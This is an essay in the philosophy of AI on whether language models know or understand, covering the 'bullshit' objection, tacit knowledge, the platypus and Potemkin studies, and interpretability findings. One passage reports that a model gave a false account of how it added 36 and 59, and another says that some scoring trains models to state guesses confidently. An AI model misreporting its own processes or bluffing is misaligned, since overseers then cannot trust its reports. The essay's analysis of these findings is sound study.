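Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater think that "hallucination" is the wrong word, because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish a hard kind of bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead people about his aims, from a soft kind, which requires no such intent. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least the soft kind, because its designers made it to produce convincing text rather than to convey truths.

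Some argue that the same process produces a model's right and wrong answers. That alone would not make the right answers lucky, since human memory also supplies both right and wrong dates for a friend's wedding. Reliabilists judge a process by how often it gets things right, and the work on familiar names suggests that a model's internal activity differs to some extent when it has no relevant information to draw on.

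The charge of indifference combines two claims, that a language model has no concern for the truth and that its answers don't depend on the facts. A pocket calculator doesn't care about anything, but its output depends on the correct answer, and changes accordingly when we enter different numbers. A bullshitter doesn't care about the truth either, and he would say the same thing whatever the facts were. Hicks and his co-authors are probably right that a language model has no concern for the truth, at least if concern requires caring about something, but its answers could still depend on the facts.

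How much a model's answers depend on the facts varies with its training. A model trained on checked solutions is not built only to sound convincing, though that description comes closer to fitting one trained on the judgments of raters who can be impressed by confidence. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise does train models to state things they have little reason to believe, which is very close to what Frankfurt called bullshit. But a student who guesses in an exam because there is no penalty does the same, and we don't conclude that she knows none of the answers.

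The objection therefore counts most against chatbots on theories like Zagzebski's, which require the right motive. On Sosa's or Goldman's, it counts against only some answers. It reasonably describes an invented birthday, but hardly describes "Canberra" from a model that gives that answer every time, whatever the wording, with a probability close to one.

### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

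People learn things from chatbots, but that doesn't show that the chatbots know those things. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a case that shows why. Stella, a primary-school teacher, is a creationist who rejects the theory of evolution on religious grounds. She thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and, in Lackey's view, come to know it, even though Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

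If Lackey is right, a speaker can pass on knowledge she doesn't have. The pupils need the teacher's statements to be reliable, and they are, because she sticks to the textbook. A person who learns from a chatbot that Canberra is the capital of Australia may therefore know it whether or not the chatbot does. This removes one argument for crediting the chatbot itself with knowledge, namely that people can gain knowledge from it.

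Some philosophers reply that Stella only relays what biologists know, so the knowledge still comes from an earlier knower. This is plausible for Stella and for most of what a chatbot says about geography, but it doesn't fit a system's proof that no mathematician had found before. Someone who checks every step of the proof knows the theorem through her own checking. If she accepts it only because the system is usually right, there may be no earlier knower unless the system is one.

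The case also bears on whether a model is more like a person or a reference book. We don't think an encyclopedia knows its contents, but we rely on it because we trust the people who wrote it. The blog post *Large Language Epistemology* points out that we can't trust a chatbot on this basis, because it combines a huge range of sources and has no identifiable authors who could vouch for a given answer. In that respect it is more like a person who has read widely. But the post concludes that models are experts only on information about the world, and compares them to someone raised on a spaceship who has studied Earth's forests entirely from a library. She would be reliable on whatever the library covered, but her own inferences would often be slightly odd.

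That warning about inferences seems fair. Yet the woman on the spaceship, despite the gap in her experience, surely knows that oaks lose their leaves in autumn, and she can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia as well as anyone else who has never been there.

A better reason to compare a model with a book is that its weights, like the text of an encyclopedia, don't change with the world once training ends. But unlike a book, a model can combine what it has stored, as in the Dallas case, and can sometimes decline to answer because it lacks the information. For a theory that explains knowledge by ability, these are the differences that matter, and they make a capable model more like a person who has memorized an old atlas than like the atlas itself.

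### Abilities and shared causes

Some researchers have described kinds of knowledge that models might have, instead of asking whether models meet a standard designed for people. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities, and contrast it with people's "worldly" knowledge. A model with instrumental knowledge can summarise a report or answer a question about capitals because it has learned the structure of the task.

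On their account, how much worldly knowledge comes with this depends on how far the language model's abilities draw on a structured model of the world. They expect a trade-off between the resources needed to build such a world model and what the tasks demand. The taxi network trained on shortest routes fits this description well, since it could give directions but couldn't cope with a detour.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the proposal, partly because it treats language models as agents when they are only models. A tide table illustrates the appeal of this objection, since it gives sailors correct predictions but can't predict anything itself. But the objection needs more argument when applied to systems that look things up, run programs and change their approach when something fails. And Yildirim and Paul could accept that a model is not an agent and still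 say that it has the abilities they describe. Their proposal is closer to know-how than to propositional knowledge, so it doesn't settle whether a model that can name Australia's capital knows that Canberra is the capital.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) looks instead at what causes a model's answers. It starts from the idea of "tacit knowledge" that the philosopher Martin Davies developed in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it, which we can't simply read off, plays the part of that rule in causing its behaviour. This is more than merely behaving as if one followed the rule, but less than having the rule written down inside, as an old-fashioned expert system does.

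Budding explains the main requirement with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One network might have a separate path to "Paris" for each way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. Another might send all the wordings through a shared mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor. Only the second has tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris. The two could give the same answers, but altering the shared mechanism would change the answer to every wording, while altering one path in the first network would change only one. Block's machine fails this test because it stores each conversation separately.

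Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't meet his conditions. He required all inputs with the relevant meaning to share an identical property that sends them to the same mechanism, but networks represent a word slightly differently in different contexts, such as "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the property doesn't have to be identical. Language models give similar words similar vectors, and this similarity can send the words to the same mechanism.

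Budding's evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They made each edit using a single fact, but it usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if they had altered a causal common factor. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread, and others changed unrelated facts. A later study found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the one where the fact seemed to be stored, so the method may not locate the common factor. The experiment also used GPT-J, an early model.

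Tacit knowledge in this sense is far from knowledge in the ordinary sense, because it can be false. After the edit in the same experiment, the model has a causal common factor that places the tower in Rome, so by Budding's conditions it has tacit knowledge of something false. She sets aside whether such states should be called "knowledge". Her account is useful for excluding systems that store every answer separately, but the kind of knowledge Gettier and his critics were arguing about also requires truth and a suitable connection with the fact.

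### Platypuses and a survey

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took the most formal approach in *Defining Knowledge*. They turned five philosophical theories of knowledge into definitions that researchers could test on a language model, then tried them on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, using the claim that platypuses are mammals.

One definition of knowledge as true belief requires a model to have high confidence in a claim and in everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that implies the claim is false. Llama 3 said that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by this definition the model didn't know that they are.

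The model did better on other definitions of knowledge. When asked to explain step by step, it listed features that platypuses share with mammals, which Fierro and colleagues counted as a justification. It also met a definition that requires only that the belief probably lead to correct predictions about relevant matters, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

The model may not have contradicted itself. A zoology teacher might also say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a generalisation with exceptions, as we say that dogs have four legs although some have lost one. In its longer explanation, the model wrote that platypuses lay eggs unlike "most other mammals", which suggests that it could handle the exception. A better test would be to ask the model whether *all* mammals give birth to live young.

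No person could meet the strict definition either. Anyone who knew a few axioms of arithmetic would have to believe everything that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has yet proved. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a sample of consequences, which is sensible, but then the sample sets the standard rather than the definition.

Some of the philosophers' names they attach to the definitions are misleading. They credit justified true belief to Nozick and say Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, although Gettier's paper appeared 18 years before Nozick's book. Nozick proposed tracking as a replacement for justified true belief, and his conditions, which the web page *Nozick and world tracking* sets out, don't mention justification. They also call Williamson a relativist and interpret his view as requiring only that a claim be in a model's "knowledge bank", although Williamson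 insists on the usual rule that what someone knows must be true. They name the definition in terms of prediction after J. L. Austin, whose essay on knowledge is better known for comparing "I know" with "I promise", since both give other people one's word.

These mistakes don't undermine Fierro and colleagues' survey, because respondents rated plain statements rather than philosophers' names. The researchers recruited 105 people, mainly through academic mailing lists. About half called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Both groups tended to favour the definitions based on justification and on intellectual virtue, and 84% of the philosophers disagreed with the definition based on a knowledge bank. The respondents then answered questions about language models.

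| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. The sample is small, so the computer scientists' split on the first question is about 13 people against 12. The respondents were also volunteers, and they answered in 2024 or earlier, before models trained to reason were common.

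The gap between the two groups is large enough to take seriously, but it has more than one possible explanation. The computer scientists mostly reported a better understanding of language models, and the philosophers a better understanding of epistemology. Computer scientists were also more open to the idea that knowledge is simply true belief, with 52% agreeing, while 49% of philosophers disagreed. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model does and still answer the first question differently, because one was thinking of the student who answers "Vienna" and the other of the travellers who found water under a rock.

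## What understanding adds to knowing

An engineer inspects an old bridge and tells Maya that it will collapse if a loaded lorry drives onto it. The engineer is competent, honest and right, so on most theories of knowledge Maya now knows that it will, but she can't say why. If someone suggests bolting a steel plate under the deck, or sending two vans across instead, she can't tell whether that would help. The engineer has found a crack in the main beam and can answer these questions easily.

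Telling Maya about the crack would not be enough for her to understand why the bridge will collapse. She could repeat the reason, but she wouldn't know what to say about the steel plate. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Understanding Why* (2015) that understanding requires abilities that people can't acquire just by hearing the explanation. Someone who understands why the bridge will collapse can explain it in their own words, work out the collapse from the crack, and work back from a collapse to its cause. They can also do this for similar cases.

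Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Stephen Grimm argues that it is, because we understand an event by knowing what it depends on. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who has read how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains and can answer any question about it. If her book was right only by luck, he says, she understands these things without knowing them. Catherine Elgin says understanding can rest partly on falsehoods, such as the physicist's ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space. If Kvanvig or Elgin is right, a language model might understand something without knowing it.

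A model could more easily be in Maya's position, giving reliable answers without grasping what they depend on. Imitation and understanding don't exclude each other, though people often ask whether a chatbot understands or only imitates. An apprentice who copies an engineer's calculations for a year may come to understand bridges well enough to assess a kind she has never seen. Another may copy them equally well and not know what to do the first time she has to assess a wooden beam.

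Kempt and Lavie, who hold that models can reason without understanding, discuss an argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg. If the argument is right, models will go wrong where two cases look alike but have different causes, because only a reasoner with expectations about causes can tell them apart. Kempt and Lavie reply that models can correct their own mistakes, which suggests they can do more than this argument allows. Researchers can test whether models make the predicted mistakes by changing what matters in a familiar problem and leaving most of the wording alone.

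### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

GPT-4o could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When researchers asked it to write in this scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme. They then asked whether the words rhymed, and it correctly said no.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly had nothing behind them. They were interested in why we trust exams. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good exams are designed around those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a question or two to catch the mistake.

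Let F be the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, only one of which is correct. A set of questions is a "keystone" if only the correct interpretation in F gets all of them right. A person who passes must then have understood the concept. But if a model can get the concept wrong in a way that no person does, its interpretation is outside F, and it may pass without understanding. This applies to any exam written for people, including the graduate-level tests on which leading models do so well.

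To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and then asked the models to use the concept.

| Task after a correct definition | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
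|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 28% | 24–33% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29–52% |

(The paper gives the first average as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. On a yes-or-no question, guessing is wrong half the time, so 0.55 corresponds to about 28% wrong.)

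The researchers also had models produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in fewer than 2%. In a broader test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had got right, answered them and graded the answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not grade that answer as correct. Across the models, the grades were wrong or inconsistent in about 31% of cases.

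Mancoridis and colleagues call this last figure a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. The figure is a lower bound if every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, but a disagreement can also come from a slip or from a badly worded question that the model wrote itself.

A correct definition alone may be weak evidence of understanding, since we wouldn't credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she had used it a few times. To check this, the researchers also required several correct classifications, but the models then did only modestly better on further questions. The comparison with people is weaker, because the researchers didn't give the same tasks to a group of people. They only gave examples of mistakes that they claim no person who understood the concept would make.

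People sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Some of those who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400. So misapplying a rule one can state doesn't by itself make a misunderstanding inhuman. GPT-4o's failure to rhyme seems stranger, though, because people who can explain ABAB and recognise a rhyme can usually produce one.

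The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates are probably too high for current models. But even then, training for reasoning did not prevent these failures. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the main test, produced wrong examples about as often as the others and tied for the worst result on editing.

Reasoning can also make some mistakes more likely. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot definitions that researchers had falsified. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. One definition concerned a standby part that takes over when the primary part fails. The researchers deleted the mention of the primary part, and the reasoning models apparently filled in the missing detail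 from prior knowledge.

A busy engineer might make the same mistake because she knows the subject too well. Cases where a model mentioned the problem in its written reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway are harder to excuse, because understanding the term should have affected the verdict.

### Familiar problems with one detail changed

In a well-known test for children, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. To say what she thinks is inside, a child has to realise that people can have false beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many new problems of this general type as six-year-olds do. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the older GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the character would be fooled.

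Later researchers found that many of these mistakes disappeared when the story explained that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann take this to mean that the models, which had never seen through a bag, lacked knowledge of bags more than the ability to represent beliefs. That may be right, but the added explanation also makes the story less like the famous version, so a model that had been reciting the usual answer would be less likely to do so.

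*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on slightly altered versions of well-known logic puzzles. All of them sometimes reproduced reasoning that belonged to the original puzzle. Newer models improved only slightly, and mostly on the puzzles' original wording. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that models struggled even with trivial additions when the material had misleading associations. It concludes that models rely on statistical associations and that talk of their "reasoning" is misleading and possibly dangerous.

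That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. People shown the word "red" in green ink are slow to name the ink's colour and sometimes get it wrong, even though they understand colours. Interference shows that associations affect the answer, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and 46 models the same everyday problems, many of which differed by only a word or two. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. It is still north of her. Another version replaces Chicago with a painting, which should make no difference. The 142 people chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50%. They were right 64% of the time for distant things like cities and 58% for nearby things like paintings.

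People averaged 71% over all the problems, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the problems are ambiguous, but carelessness doesn't explain the human mistakes. When a second group of 70 people later saw questions they had already got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even defended them.

If understanding required correct answers to every altered version of a problem, many people would not count as understanding which way is north. A fairer standard would compare how much a change in wording affects people and language models, and whether they correct a mistake when someone points it out.

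Studdiford and Lupyan draw a stronger conclusion, that people and models both reason largely by matching patterns. They found artificial neurons that responded to the particular content of a problem and others that responded to its structure. Disturbing the first group reduced the resemblance between the models' answers and people's more than disturbing the second. This is good evidence about the models, but nobody can do the same experiment on the human participants. The most accurate models also resembled people less closely, so whatever explains the resemblance may not be what makes models accurate.

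### How a model adds 36 and 59

We can only guess why a model fails on an altered task. Researchers can also look at how a network gets an answer right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas example, added 36 and 59.

The model used several routes at once. One gave a rough estimate of 92 for the sum, another gave a final digit of 5, and a third gave an ending of 95. Together these results favoured 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

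Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for calculating them.

The model's answer was false as an account of what it had just done, but it correctly explained why 36 and 59 make 95, and Hills's conditions concern that kind of explanation. Someone can understand why a sum comes out as it does and be wrong about how her own brain produced it, much as a fluent reader can recognise a word without being able to describe how she does it. So the false report is a failure of self-knowledge, and understanding arithmetic doesn't obviously require self-knowledge.

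There is still a problem if the explanation is unrelated to the calculation. When a pupil explains carrying, we expect her to carry in unfamiliar sums, because we assume the explanation describes something she can use. For example, the school method still works for 36 + 57 in base eight, where the digits stop at 7. In base eight, 6 and 7 make 15, so we write 5 and carry 1, and the total is 115. A calculation that relied only on which last digits go together in base ten would give a last digit of 3.

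If the model can solve such sums by writing out the method it described, it has more than a recited explanation, even though it uses shortcuts for easy sums, as many adults do. If it keeps giving base-ten endings while explaining carrying perfectly, it is like a pupil who has memorised the teacher's words. We can't tell from the addition study alone which is true of the model.

### From concepts to principles

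In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose a way to relate findings like these to theories of understanding. They argue that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what a system connects.

| Level | What the system connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
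| State of the world | Things and their properties, as facts that may change | The board inside the Othello network |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that produces them | A network that learned clock arithmetic |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature became active when the model processed the bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages, or pictures of it. It was most active only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature connects many descriptions of the bridge and affects what the model says.

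The middle level is less clearly a kind of understanding. A system that connects Marie Curie with physics has a fact, but someone can have that fact without understanding anything about her work. By Hills's standard, having the fact is closer to propositional knowledge than to understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz see sensitivity to how the parts of a system fit together as a hallmark of understanding. They have a better case in Othello, where one move can flip discs all over the board, so the state of each square depends on the others. In a network trained on expert games, the predicted move depended on squares across the board, while in one trained on random games it depended only on the squares that made the move legal. But the network that failed when researchers forced it off its preferred line of play was also trained on expert games, so depending on more of the board may not mean understanding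 the game better.

The clock-arithmetic network provides the best evidence for the highest level. Its clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 made 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. It did well on new sums only after about 10,000 passes through its training examples. In simplified form, the method it learned gives each possible answer c to a + b the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum is over five values of k. Each value of k corresponds to a circle on which the numbers wrap around k times. With k = 1 alone, the right answer to 55 + 71 would score 1 and its neighbours, 12 and 14, would score 0.998, so a little noise could produce a mistake. With k = 40, to take an example, the neighbours would score −0.61. Adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out.

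The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that the general method had been developing while the network still seemed only to be memorising. A penalty on large weights then gradually removed the memorised answers, and performance on new sums rose sharply. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network had replaced a list of separate facts with the principle that connects them, and that doing so satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding.

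A wall clock also adds by going round a circle, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. The network learned its method, but a learned method can be just as narrow as a built-in one. This network can't explain a sum or work out what would happen on a clock with 114 positions. It has one of the abilities that Hills lists, drawing correct conclusions in new cases, but only for one type of problem. That ability is perhaps an ingredient of understanding, and a larger system might combine it with the others.

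Beckmann and Queloz accept a related limit, that the network's method stays fixed once training ends. They therefore call its understanding "crystallized", as opposed to "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle on the spot. The usual test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule. Beckmann and Queloz reported in 2025 that language models typically did worse than people on these puzzles, but argued that a method fixed during training can still amount to a form of understanding.

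### A committee inside the network

A large model rarely relies on one method. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway that made all sports more likely and another, triggered by the name, that favoured basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare such a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Some of the model's mechanisms apply a general principle, while others retrieve a memorised answer or follow a crude shortcut.

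A language model can get an answer wrong even when part of it handles the logic correctly. Researchers studying simple logical arguments found a mechanism that processed an argument's form correctly, but others that responded to its content could override it. The model was less willing to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

In 2025 Jack Merullo and others tried to separate the two kinds of mechanism. They identified weights that mattered for many different inputs and weights that mattered for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed the model's ability to recite text verbatim and answer questions from memory, but largely spared its ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text. A model can therefore lose many of its facts and keep much of its ability to work things out, as we would expect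 if knowing facts is partly separate from grasping connections.

Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture gives us less reason to trust a model than a person who gives the same answers. People also use shortcuts, but they can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. That is true of scientists at work, but less obviously true of the people who were asked twice where the painting was and defended the wrong answer. The stronger reason for caution is that we can't tell from a good answer which mechanism in the mixture produced it, and a worse one may produce the next answer.

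### More than one kind of understanding

In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of those who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest there may be more than one kind of understanding. People rely on concepts that compress experience into simple models of causes, which let them predict and explain with little data. Language models can draw on statistical connections across more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer expect language models to do better on problems that require a huge store of recorded knowledge, and people to do better where there is little data but the causes are strong.

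This suggestion helps explain why a system can look brilliant on one question and foolish on the next. But it could also make the claim that models understand too easy to defend, because no failure on a human test would count against that claim if every failure only revealed a different kind of understanding. Any kind of understanding worth having should let a system explain and predict in cases it hasn't met. The networks that learned taxi routes and orbits without learning a usable map or law did badly by that standard, even though they did well on familiar tasks.

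Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion also fits the engineer and her tools. An experienced engineer may see at once that a crack's location makes it dangerous. A system trained on the records of a million bridges might detect a risk from a combination of age, traffic and weather that no engineer would notice. If it could also predict which repairs would lower the risk, and those predictions proved correct, we would have good reason to credit it with some understanding of bridges, even if it couldn't state the laws of mechanics. If it could only rank bridges by risk, it would be like Maya, very well informed but without that understanding.

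### What "real" understanding would change

A sceptic may say that even a system that passed all these tests would lack real understanding. Suppose the engineer and a model give the same advice about the cracked bridge, including on repairs nobody has tried. We can then ask the sceptic what the engineer has that the model lacks, and how anyone could find out.

She might mean that the engineer would keep getting new cases right and the model wouldn't. We can observe that difference, and sceptics who pointed to GPT-4o's rhymes had found one like it. She might instead mean that the engineer works from a few principles and the model from thousands of shortcuts. Researchers can look for this inside a network, and it should also show in behaviour, because a collection of shortcuts tends to fail in scattered places where none of them applies.

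Or the sceptic might mean the experience of understanding, the feeling that something suddenly makes sense. A model may well not have that experience. But the feeling is a poor guide to understanding even in people, who often feel they understand zips and toilets until they try to explain them. An engineer who lost the feeling after an illness but could still work out why bridges fail would rightly keep her job, while someone who had the feeling without the ability shouldn't inspect bridges.

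A sceptic persuaded by the Chinese room could say that the model's words mean nothing to it, so it has no thoughts about bridges that it could connect. If this objection succeeds, it rules out ordinary knowledge as well as understanding, so it gives no reason to think that a model knows the bridge will fall but doesn't understand why.

She could also reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings. No experiment could refute that, because it is a claim about how to use a word. But the people responsible for the bridge would still have to distinguish advisers who can say what a steel plate would do from those who can only repeat that the beam is cracked, and they would need another word for the difference.
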